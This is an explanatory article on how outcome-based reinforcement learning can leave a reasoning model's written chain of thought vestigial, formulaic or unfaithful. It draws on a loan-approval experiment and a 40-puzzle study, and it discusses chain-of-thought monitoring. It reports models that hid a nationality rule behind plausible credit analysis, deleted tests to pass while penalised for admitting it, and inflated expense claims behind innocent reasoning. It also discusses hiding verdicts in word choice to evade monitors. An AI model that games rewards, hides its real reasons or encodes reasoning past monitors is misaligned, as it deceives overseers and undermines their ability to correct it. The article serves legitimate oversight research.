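# When outcome-based reinforcement learning makes visible reasoning vestigial or ritualistic

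## Outcome rewards, written reasoning and the ways it can lose its function

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before its final answer or action. Researchers call this text a chain of thought (CoT) or a reasoning trace ("trace" for short). Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning on outcomes. A program checks the final answer, and training then makes the text that led up to a correct answer more likely. In the simplest version, nobody grades the trace.

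Depending on the conditions, outcome-based reinforcement learning can lead a model to write long, useful reasoning. It can also make the reasoning shorter or formulaic, or leave it in place while the model reaches its answer without it. Which conditions produce which result is partly a question about how these models learn. It also matters in practice because developers increasingly supervise AI systems by reading what the systems write before acting.

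### What one forward pass can compute

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, it runs the whole text so far through a fixed stack of layers, in what is called a forward pass. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each layer processes every position of the text at once and passes its results to the next layer. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) compare the layers to the parallel stages of a circuit of limited depth. Each stage can do many operations at once, but the number of stages does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. A calculation in which each step depends on the previous one can therefore need more layers than the model has.

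A model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result, which the next forward pass can read at the bottom layer and build on. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that information has no other route from later layers back to earlier ones, so a long enough chain of serial steps has to pass through the trace at some point.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without a trace, a transformer of constant depth and constant numerical precision can do only as many serial computations as its depth allows. It can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class that constant-depth circuits of modest size can handle using AND, OR and NOT gates. With T written steps (and internal vectors that grow slowly with the input), the same kind of model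 can solve anything that a circuit of T gates can solve. But if the trace's length grows only with the logarithm of the input, the model stays inside AC⁰.

These theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, but training may not find that setting. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary benchmarks by testing three models with and without written steps. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps, the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B scored 23.1% when it had to answer immediately and 91.1% with written steps. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge it scored 90.5% either way, and on MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, it gained less than five points. Results on the HumanEval programming test were mixed, as written steps lowered this model's score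 by 28.7 points but raised a larger Qwen model's by 23.2. Kurtulush warns that the models may have been trained on the ARC and MMLU questions, in which case the high scores without written steps would reflect memory more than easy computation.

Even with that caveat, the gap between word problems and science questions is very large. The model needs the trace for some tasks, while for others the trace is nearly optional, and outcome rewards apply the same pressure in both cases.

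### One step of outcome-based training

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer or result, whatever the reasoning trace contains. When a program checks the answer, this is usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and then used to train its best-known reasoning model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

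In each training step, the model samples a group of responses to every question in a batch. Each response consists of a trace and an answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone, produced 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step. A checker gives response i a reward r_i by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running its code against tests. R1-Zero could also receive a format reward for placing its trace between designated tags, but no part of the reward depended on the trace's content.

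The algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here G is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. The advantage measures how much better a response scored than the average for the same question. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 responses are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one response in 16 is right, its advantage rises to about +3.87. If all 16 are right, every response scores the same as the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

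Finally the algorithm changes the model's weights. Two safeguards keep the change small: a limit on how far one update can push the probabilities, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Leaving those aside, response i moves the weights in the direction

A_i · Σ_t ∇ log π(o_t | q, o_<t)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to token o_t, given the question q and the tokens before it. The sum runs over every token in the response, and the same A_i multiplies all of them. A stray "wait" in a correct response gets the same advantage as the line with the decisive calculation.

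So training shapes the trace even though the trace is never graded. Korbak and colleagues describe traces as optimised indirectly, "by their contribution in leading the model to a highly rewarded final answer". This slightly overstates the role of contribution, because within a single response the update does not distinguish tokens that contributed from tokens that were merely present. Over many samples, text that appears equally often in good and bad responses is pushed up about as much as down, while text that tends to accompany success becomes more likely whether or not it helped. This can produce vestigial reasoning, meaning trace text that accompanied reward during training but that the model does not need for its answer.

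The alternative is process supervision, which grades the steps themselves. In the *DeepSeekMath* version, a second model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. Many training runs mix the two approaches. R1-Zero's traces switched between English and Chinese, so for the finished R1 the developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. A length penalty, which lowers the score of longer responses, also acts directly on the trace. Because such additions can change the written reasoning, an experiment that includes one is weaker evidence about outcome rewards alone.

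Outcome training does not always shorten reasoning traces, either. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer, and it checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often.

### Four faults that come apart

The worry that reasoning will "degrade" under training can refer to several different changes. The reasoning trace may get shorter. It may become formulaic or ritualistic, following much the same pattern whatever the input. The answer may stop depending on the trace. Or a reader may no longer be able to learn anything from the trace, which can happen even when the prose is readable, if it omits the steps that mattered. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores legibility and coverage separately.

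These faults can occur independently, as a simple calculation shows. Asked for 23 × 17 + 58, a model might write "23 × 17 = 391, and 391 + 58 = 449", then answer 449. This working is easy to follow, but the answer doesn't depend on it if the model can do the calculation in a single forward pass and still answers 449 when the working is deleted or its figures are changed.

Suppose another model cannot do the sum in one pass, and training has left it with a private code in which "lamp river stone" stands for the digits 3, 9 and 1. Its answer goes wrong if those words are deleted, but a reader can't understand them. The length of the reasoning is a separate matter from whether it is readable and whether the model needs it. The note "391, 449" is short, but it is readable and may be essential. A model that opens every such problem with a paragraph about multiplying first, adding next and checking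 carefully can write at length without recording anything about this particular sum.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, draw the same line between use and readability, which they call causal importance and sufficiency. Causal importance is how much the final answer changes when someone cuts, alters or removes the trace, and sufficiency is whether a reader can recover the answer from the trace alone. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) gives a laboratory example of the opaque case, showing that transformers can learn to use meaningless filler tokens in place of written steps on certain constructed tasks.

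### How researchers test a trace

The standard tests of whether written reasoning causally affects a model's answer come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They collected reasoning traces from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks, cut each trace off after every sentence, and asked for an answer at each point. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the rest of the trace did not produce it. The trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

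How much the answers depended on the trace was only loosely related to how much the trace improved accuracy. On the logic test LogiQA, writing a trace raised accuracy by about one point, yet AQuA was the only task where answers depended on the trace more. Lanham and colleagues also tested models of different sizes on addition problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. The answer was more often the same with and without a trace for larger models and for easier sums. This fits the account of forward passes above, in which a model relies less on written steps as more of the task fits into one pass.

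The experiment is limited evidence about today's models because its traces averaged four sentences and the model had learned from human preference ratings rather than from long training on checked answers. Lanham and colleagues also stress that they could not independently observe the model's computation, so a trace that passes their tests could still misdescribe it. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) still uses the same four tests to compare traces in different languages.

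Besides truncating the trace, those tests change its content. Researchers insert a mistake and let the model continue from it, reword the text to destroy any code hidden in the phrasing, or replace the whole trace with filler. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives the simplest form of the filler test, which replaces the trace with three dots and scores 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it does not. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that filler made their model no more accurate than answering directly. Some newer models do gain a little accuracy from filler, so that result no longer holds for every model.

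Yu and colleagues repeated their training runs with models that had to answer immediately after the question, without writing any reasoning. If such a model improves as much as one that reasons in writing first, learning the task did not require written reasoning.

To detect formulaic traces, researchers compare traces across inputs using mutual information, which here measures how much you can learn about the input from the trace. Traces can differ in wording from sample to sample and still carry almost no information about which problem they belong to.

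In a hint test, researchers plant a hint in the prompt, confirm that it influenced the answer, and check whether the trace mentions it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares the method to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and seeing whether the student mentions the note. Researchers disagree about how much it proves when a trace omits the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that such a trace can still be faithful, and its filler test is one way to check whether the trace affected the answer.

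### Why developers read traces, and what vestigial text is not

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which observers can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to the institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is now typical for one AI agent to monitor another by reviewing both its actions and its reasoning text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading reasoning traces as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Korbak and colleagues report that models that exploited flaws in their tasks often first wrote something as blunt as "Let's hack". A monitor that catches such a line can block the action or send it for review.

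All of this depends on the trace being related to the action. If a task is too hard for the model to do without writing, at least some of the reasoning has to appear in the trace. Korbak and colleagues caution that when the model can do the task without writing, a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence of safety, because the harmful part of the reasoning may have happened inside the forward passes.

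A trace can be uninformative without being deceptive. A model conceals its reasoning when it shapes its text to mislead the reader. This takes some incentive, which developers can create by accident if they penalise traces that mention cheating. It also takes the ability to control the trace. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its reasoning models still struggled with this, but Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase the ability. Vestigial reasoning requires neither the incentive nor the ability. If only the answer earns reward, a trace that describes the real computation and an unrelated trace can earn the same reward, so there is no pressure to remove the unrelated one.

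The tests above do not always distinguish leftover text from a cover story. If a model computes its answer inside a forward pass, deleting the trace leaves the answer unchanged in both cases. The training history is more informative, especially whether the reward ever depended on the trace's content. Korbak and colleagues also suggest checking whether models obscure their reasoning when they know it is being monitored. Leftover text should not change much under that test, since it was never there for the reader's benefit.

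## Loan decisions: a trace the model no longer needs

Much of the discussion of vestigial reasoning goes back to one small experiment. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to approve or reject loans by a rule they never stated to it, then checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the rule. They warn that the research is preliminary and falls short of publication standards. But because they chose the rule, they could compare each trace with what determined the decision, which is rarely possible.

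### The hidden rule

The model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with seven billion parameters. Each prompt described an invented applicant for a $5,000 loan, giving age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, yearly income and yearly expenses. About half the applicants were American and half Canadian. Incomes ranged from $50,000 to $65,000, and expenses were usually within about $1,000 of income. The model had to act as a loan officer, write a step-by-step analysis of whether the applicant would repay, and then recommend "approve" or "reject".

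In the main run, the correct answer was "approve" for every Canadian and "reject" for every American. Arditi and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, sampling eight responses per applicant. Each response could earn up to 2 points for following the rule, up to 0.5 for correct formatting and up to 0.5 for giving one of the two permitted answers. The content of the analysis did not affect the score.

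The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps, and its recommendations on 2,000 new applicants matched the rule 99.5% of the time. Its traces showed little sign of the rule. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 42.8% of responses before training and 43.9% after, mostly in an opening recap of the application, and the model never gave nationality as a reason.

Instead, the model wrote ordinary-sounding credit analysis that supported whichever decision the rule required. Arditi and colleagues show this with two applications that differ only in the applicant's nationality. In both, he is a 65-year-old administrator whose expenses exceed his income by $1,090. For the Canadian, the model called the deficit too small to be a major concern and praised his stable job. For the American, it treated the same deficit as a sign of financial strain and added that he might soon retire.

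### Rules that a loan officer could defend

A chat model may avoid citing nationality because its earlier training taught it that lending on that basis is wrong. Arditi and colleagues therefore tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income (income minus expenses). The model learned all of them except a rule that approved only applicants whose highest qualification was a high school degree, which it learned only partly.

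A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each response mentioned the deciding attribute and whether it used that attribute to justify the decision. Mentions of gender rose from about 75% to about 98%, the largest increase for any rule. But the share of traces that used the deciding attribute to justify the decision changed only slightly, and for most rules it stayed modest. The clear exception was "approve if net income > 0", where the explanations reflected the rule.

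Under the reverse rule, "approve if net income < 0", the model still discussed net income often, as it had before training, but now it played down whatever the figure was. It said one applicant's $90 surplus left very little room for more debt, which counted against the loan, and called another applicant's $940 deficit insignificant, which counted in favour. Either passage alone could pass for cautious lending, and the judge credited the model with using net income. The model was rejecting people for having money left over, but a reader would notice this only by comparing the two passages.

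The judge read one trace at a time, so it could not detect this. Arditi and colleagues conclude that their method probably overstates how faithful the traces were.

### Taking the trace away

*Do models say what they learn?* shows that the traces left out the real reason for the model's decisions. A follow-up post, *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), considered whether the model needed the traces, and predicted that the trained model would make similar decisions without them. Arditi tested this by forcing each response to begin at the recommendation.

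| Condition | Decisions that matched the nationality rule |
|---|---|
| Trace, then recommendation | 99.5% |
| Recommendation only, original instructions | 73.6% |
| Recommendation only, instructions that no longer ask for an analysis | 81.3% |

The post concludes that the reasoning is vestigial because the model can usually do the work without it. That is fair, but guessing would score about 50% here. Without the reasoning, the model kept a little under two-thirds of its advantage over guessing in the better condition and just under half in the other. Its error rate rose from one in 200 to roughly one in five or one in four, depending on the condition.

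The post attributes the loss to the unfamiliar format, since the model had never been trained to answer immediately. The higher score with the modified instructions fits that explanation, but writing the analysis may also have helped the model apply the rule. Briefly training the model to answer without a trace would help to separate the two explanations. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by training separate models that never write a trace.

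Arditi and colleagues had already run a different test, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. They took 1,200 responses whose traces never mentioned nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, left the trace unchanged and asked for the recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, although the rule now required the opposite answer. This suggests that the decision depends mostly on the trace.

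The two results are compatible. The loan model can mostly manage when its trace is deleted, but when the trace is present, the model follows it even if the prompt gives a different nationality. One commenter on the original write-up suggested that the model has in effect decided before it starts writing. On this account, the analysis stores the verdict, and the model reads it back in the final step because that has always worked. Arditi agreed that the trace serves as a "reliable cache".

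Further tests in the same discussion fit this description. When Arditi let the model add to the frozen analysis before answering, the share of unchanged recommendations fell from 85% to 75%. When he deleted the second half of each trace, about 150 of 300 tokens, and let the model write a new ending, about 37% stayed the same. So the verdict seems to be spread through the text, and the model can reverse it if allowed to write more. The commenter expected the model to depend less on the trace after longer or more varied training, since the nationality in the prompt is a more reliable guide, but no one in the discussion tested this.

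The model therefore still uses these traces, though it mostly doesn't need them. A reader can predict the recommendation from the tone of the analysis, but will come away with the wrong reason for it.

### Why training leaves the text in place

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that reinforcement learning need not make traces efficient, because a sentence can appear in a rewarded trace without helping to earn the reward. Its author had expected training to make every token useful.

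Suppose that early in training, before the model has learned the rule, it receives a loan application from a Canadian teacher. The model samples four responses, some of which include the sentence "The applicant has a stable job." For simplicity, a correct recommendation earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and nothing else affects the reward.

| Response | Includes the job sentence? | Recommendation | Reward | Advantage |
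|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Approve | 1 | +1 |
| B | Yes | Approve | 1 | +1 |
| C | Yes | Reject | 0 | −1 |
| D | No | Reject | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. We can treat the sentence as a single yes-or-no choice, where p is the probability that the model writes it. The gradient for the log-odds of writing it is 1 − p in a response that includes the sentence and −p in one that omits it. If p is one half, multiplying each gradient by the response's advantage gives +½, +½, −½ and +½, a total of +1. Response D contributes a positive amount because training discourages a bad response that lacked the sentence. The model becomes more likely to write about the stable job, although the rule has nothing to do with jobs.

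For an American applicant, the same sentence would tend to accompany wrong approvals, so training would discourage it. Over many applicants, training would teach the model to write favourably about Canadians and unfavourably about Americans, much as it did for the two administrators.

Averaged over many samples, the push on the sentence is

p(1 − p) × (average advantage with the sentence − average advantage without it).

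Later in training, the model has learned to get from nationality to the answer directly. Responses with the sentence are now right exactly as often as responses without it, so the bracket is zero. Individual updates can still change the sentence's probability. If three responses out of four are right, each right response has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. The sentence becomes less likely if the wrong response contains it and more likely if the wrong response lacks it, but these changes cancel over many samples.

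By the end of training, the model is 99.5% accurate. If its errors were independent, all eight responses in a group would be right about 96% of the time, so the model would learn nothing from most applicants. The sentence about the job no longer has a function, but the reward does nothing to remove it. GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model would, if anything, preserve it, because that model also wrote similar sentences.

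The same formula applies to a sentence that gives the real reason, such as "Approve, because the applicant is Canadian." Early in training, this sentence would almost guarantee the right answer, so the term in brackets would be large. But a chat model almost never writes it, so p and the push are both close to zero, and in practice training may never sample the sentence. Arditi and colleagues note in retrospect that training can hardly reinforce a pattern that never appears.

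Meanwhile, every correct answer strengthens the direct link from nationality to recommendation, whatever the trace contains. The post describes this as a race between explicit and implicit strategies. Explicit reasoning spreads only while it earns more reward than answering directly. Once the model does equally well in a single forward pass, training no longer favors explicit reasoning, and the model tends to keep writing whatever mixture of traces it had reached. The outcome depends on how often the original model reasoned explicitly and correctly, and on how hard the task is to learn in a single pass. The post offers the same explanation for why models' disclosure of planted hints levels off during training.

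### How well the evidence supports this account

The net-income rules provide the best support from the loan experiment itself. Before training, Arditi and colleagues measured how using each attribute in the trace correlated with giving the correct answer. Training tended to increase explicit use of attributes with a positive correlation and reduce explicit use of those with a negative one.

The post's explanation predicts this. An untrained model that brings up net income will usually treat a surplus as good, so under "approve if net income > 0" the honest explanation tends to be rewarded from the start. Under the reverse rule, the same explanation leads to wrong answers, and the responses that score well ignore net income, play it down or focus on something else, such as a master's degree. Training reinforces those responses, which produces the odd passages about the $90 surplus and the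 $940 deficit. However, the shifts in explicit use were modest and come from a handful of rules on one model.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put the underlying idea on firmer ground. They consider any trait that someone can score in a response, such as whether it contains a certain phrase, and show that one training step changes the trait's average level by

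ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is a response's score for the trait and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that response's probability. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits change under natural selection. (The full equation has a second term for traits whose score changes as the model changes. For traits of the text it is zero.)

Soubki and colleagues simulated 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each. Reward depended on a hidden quality, and some responses had a trait that was only correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, but it could not spread if no response had it to begin with. The job sentence and the missing nationality sentence illustrate these same conditions.

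Their experiments on real language models are less direct evidence about reasoning traces. In one, a very small model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and it was rewarded only for correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, it did not. But following suggestions that are often right helps a weak model answer correctly, so this trait was helping to earn reward.

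A second experiment tracked internal features of a two-billion-parameter model as it trained on school word problems. Features that were uncorrelated with reward at the start stayed close to their original levels overall, as leftover text should. Soubki and colleagues also point out that the equation explains changes between one version of a model and the next but does not predict them. A developer therefore cannot use it to predict which parts of a trace will become vestigial.

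Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the same question more broadly. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Part of the motivation is that qualitative arguments, such as the vestigial account, currently dominate the subject. The framework supports that account's general approach of explaining a behaviour by what training selected for, but it neither confirms nor corrects the specific claim about loan traces.

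The diversity of the training may also matter. *Physics of RL*, a post built around a toy mathematical model, proposes that more diverse training favours models that reason about how to get reward over models with habits that happen to earn it. The loan run had one rule and one format, so on that view it should favour habits.

### Would a length penalty remove the leftovers?

In the comments on *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, one reader doubted that unused text would remain in the trace if developers pushed hard for short traces, rewarded only outcomes and tested the model on the kind of input it had trained on. The reader guessed that the known examples failed to meet at least one of these conditions. Some came from unfamiliar inputs, and others from training that penalised what the trace contained.

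An OpenAI coding experiment discussed in the post belongs in the second group. The model could pass its tests by deleting them, and a monitor penalised any trace that mentioned the plan. The model then wrote what looked like long attempts to solve the problem before deleting the tests anyway. The post's author speculates that these attempts are left over from a time when they sometimes succeeded. Another commenter described a model that inflated expense claims while writing innocent reasoning, and kept inflating them when the reasoning was deleted. Its training also penalised traces that contained explicit plans to lie.

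The loan experiment is harder to dismiss. Its reward ignored the content of the trace, and the model wrote its misleading analyses for applicants like those in training. The experiment lacked only pressure to keep traces short, since responses could run to 512 tokens and a typical trace was about 300.

With a length penalty, training would gradually remove the job sentence. Once accuracy no longer depends on the sentence, including it makes a response slightly longer, so the response scores slightly worse and the bracket in the formula becomes negative. The post's author agreed that a penalty would probably work, but noted that it is technically a form of process supervision.

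The author nevertheless advised against it, because a model under pressure to fit more reasoning into fewer tokens might learn to compress that reasoning into a code people cannot read. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose view came up in the discussion, would prefer models to babble freely, because a model that learns to choose its words carefully might also learn to choose words that avoid suspicion.

Lukas Finnveden has argued the opposite, that long traces give a model more room to hide information. A loan verdict is a single yes or no, so a model could encode it across 300 tokens with only a slight bias in each word. The analyses of the two administrators already come close to this, since the overall tone of each passage conveys the verdict. The post's author suggested measuring how much a length penalty encourages hidden codes, and thought that paraphrasing each sentence of the trace during training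 might be enough to prevent them.

Leftover text may also be worth keeping because it gives some information, though unreliable, about how the model used to approach a prompt. With a length penalty, the loan model would probably write no analysis at all, and a reader would learn nothing. The post compares the existing traces to fossils, which biologists find useful even though they do not match living animals.

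How much a reader learns from a trace depends on the rule. Under "approve if net income > 0", the old reasoning happens to match the new rule, so a reader would be well informed. Under the nationality rule, a reader of any single trace would believe the decision was about money. The traces become useful if someone compares many of them and asks why the same deficit is described as trivial for one applicant and alarming for another. But Arditi and colleagues note that approval rates by nationality would expose the bias more easily, if someone thought to check nationality.

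A model can solve the loan task by noticing one word. Another commenter asked what would happen with a mathematical proof that takes twenty lines to write and that a model cannot find in a single pass. The post's author expected a partial version of the same effect, in which the model works out lines 1 to 5 in one pass and lines 6 to 10 in the next, but still writes all twenty. Some lines of that trace would be essential and others no longer needed, and a reader could not easily tell them apart.

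## Forty puzzle tasks: accuracy that rises without the reasoning mattering

The loan model could learn its rule by detecting one word, so the loan experiment is a poor guide to how often outcome training leaves reasoning unused. Yu and colleagues looked for the effect across 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a library of programs that generate puzzles and score the answers. The tasks include small sudokus, matrix manipulation, geometry, letter counting and questions about family relationships.

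The main results come from Qwen2.5-3B, a chat model with three billion parameters. Yu and colleagues repeated the runs on the 1.5B and 7B versions and on Llama 3.2-3B. None of these models had been through RLVR. For each task, the researchers trained the model with GRPO on 20,000 examples, sampling eight responses per question. They instructed it to reason between one pair of tags, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and to answer between another pair, and they rewarded only the answer.

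### Measuring use and readability

The first metric, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is a graded version of the truncation test. Suppose a model writes a trace of T tokens and then gives the answer y. Yu and colleagues keep only the first k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record p_k, the probability that it gives y. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full trace, and average over all the cuts:

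CIR = (1/T) · Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T), for k = 1, …, T

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes (the model gives y or it doesn't), so the divergence is

JS(p, q) = h((p + q)/2) − (h(p) + h(q))/2

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of an event with probability p. The divergence is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and 1 if one is 0 and the other is 1.

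Take two invented traces of five tokens each. Both end with the model 90% likely to give its answer.

| Tokens kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A: probability of the answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Trace B: probability of the answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.006 |

For trace A, the first three cuts contribute 0.531 each, the fourth contributes 0.147 and the last contributes nothing. The total is 1.74, and dividing by five gives 0.35. For trace B, the first two cuts contribute only 0.014 each, because the model was already 80% likely to give the same answer after one token. (Natural logarithms would make every score about 31% smaller.)

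The second metric, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), concerns the reader. Yu and colleagues first delete the answer wherever it appears word for word in the trace. They then ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the remaining trace t′ to an answer, once with the question q in view and once without it:

SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

where ŷ is the verifier's answer. If the trace contains the working, hiding the question should make no difference. If the trace is vague, the verifier can perhaps get somewhere with the question in front of it, but not without. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-mini gave almost the same scores (a correlation of 0.97).

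Yu and colleagues point out that SR is a lenient test because a trace can skip steps and still score 1. Neither metric measures whether the reasoning is correct.

### Results on the 40 tasks

Training generally raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. After training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. Yu and colleagues interpret a score near zero as a sign that the model had effectively decided on its answer before it began writing.

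Scores did not decline on about half the tasks, so outcome rewards do not always weaken the link between trace and answer. A task's initial score gives some indication of its final score. Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.40 between initial and final CIR, and 0.62 for SR. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved.

CIR and SR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Across all 40 tasks, changes in accuracy correlated with changes in SR (ρ = 0.57), but their correlation with changes in CIR was weak and not statistically significant (ρ = 0.17).

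Training raised the 3B model's accuracy on both advanced_geometry and manipulate_matrix, but only the geometry traces show the calculation. On advanced_geometry, the model learned to write out slopes, equations of lines and the point where the lines cross. Each result feeds into the next, and a reader can redo the calculation. On manipulate_matrix, the model has to transform a grid of numbers by following a list of operations, such as mirroring the grid or removing a column. Here the traces were reduced to restating the instructions. One lists the operations in order, from removing the third column to the final mirroring, without writing down any intermediate matrix.

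Other traces had even less content. A trained Qwen model, given a futoshiki (a number puzzle with inequality signs between cells), wrote only that the player needs to solve the puzzle to find the correct numbers. By the end of training on the same task, Llama 3.2-3B's trace was "reasoning process here", the placeholder its instructions had used to show where the reasoning should go.

The geometry result does not hold for every model. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues describe a run in which the model's geometry traces explained what an altitude of a triangle is early in training, but told the reader to use the formula by the end. They attribute this decline to the 3B model, which contradicts the main text, so the traces probably came from the 1.5B model.

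Yu and colleagues also trained on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The 45-point gain in accuracy is slightly below the 50-point mark, but that mark is better read as a rough description of the puzzle results than as a threshold.

The trace they print from the end of that run is longer and more detailed than the one from the start, but its reasoning is wrong. The problem asks for the area between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|, which is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5). The model instead describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5 and gets 4.5, which is the correct area. An outcome reward gives this response the same score as one with correct reasoning. The answer may depend on the incorrect geometry, or the model may have settled on 4.5 first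 and found a triangle to fit it.

### The same tasks without any writing

A low CIR doesn't show whether the model needed written reasoning to learn the task. To test this, Yu and colleagues ran the same training on a direct-answer version of the 3B model, which wrote no trace.

On tasks where the reasoning model ended with both metrics below 0.15, it did no better than the model that wrote no traces. Its final accuracy was about five points lower on average (a difference of −0.053). On tasks where at least one metric ended higher, the reasoning model was 18 points more accurate on average.

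This comparison does not put a model into an unfamiliar format, as the deletion test on the loan model did, and it does not depend on how CIR is calculated. The low-scoring traces were hardly used at the end of training, and a model without them learned about as much from the same rewards. This is strong evidence that they were vestigial, at least for reaching the accuracy seen in these runs.

### Reasoning the models never found

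The last qualification matters because the same puzzles benefit from better written reasoning. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both metrics had ended near zero, including mini_sudoku, futoshiki, rotate_matrix and manipulate_matrix. They asked a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to write solutions as if teaching a student. Before starting reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the small model on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these traces, training it to reproduce the reasoning but not the final answers.

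| Expert traces before reinforcement learning | Final CIR (approx.) | Final SR (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Without expert traces, accuracy on these tasks levelled off at about 0.3. With the larger sets of traces, it kept improving for longer and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63. On manipulate_matrix, the model now wrote down the grid after each operation.

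Written steps might still help with these puzzles, despite the result of the direct-answer control. The small model could reach about 30% accuracy without useful reasoning, and its attempts at reasoning were too poor for the reward to reinforce anything better. The same problem kept the loan model from ever citing nationality.

Fine-tuning changed the starting traces but not the tasks, and the final scores changed too. This suggests that the correlation between initial and final scores doesn't arise only because some tasks require written steps, both before and after training, and others don't.

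*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. In its simplified model of RLVR, a language model chooses one of a fixed set of skills at each step, and training reinforces a correct choice only as far as it raises the chance of a correct final answer. If correct steps have no such advantage, training can settle on the wrong sequence of steps even though the model can represent the right one. The result can then depend on the quality of the base model.

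It is less clear how much of the extra accuracy came from the reasoning itself. Two or eight examples contain very little information about how to solve sudokus, yet they were enough to keep the traces readable and in use. The higher accuracy came with the larger sets, which may also have taught the model new methods. The experiment lacks the matching control, a direct-answer model trained on o3-mini's solutions.

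### When a low score is misleading

CIR is an average over tokens, so it also falls when a model works out its answer early and then checks it. Suppose trace A above continued for another 20 tokens of checking, with the probability of the answer steady at 0.9. The total would still be 1.74, but it would be divided by 25 instead of 5, so the score would drop from 0.35 to 0.07 even though the first four tokens mattered as much as before.

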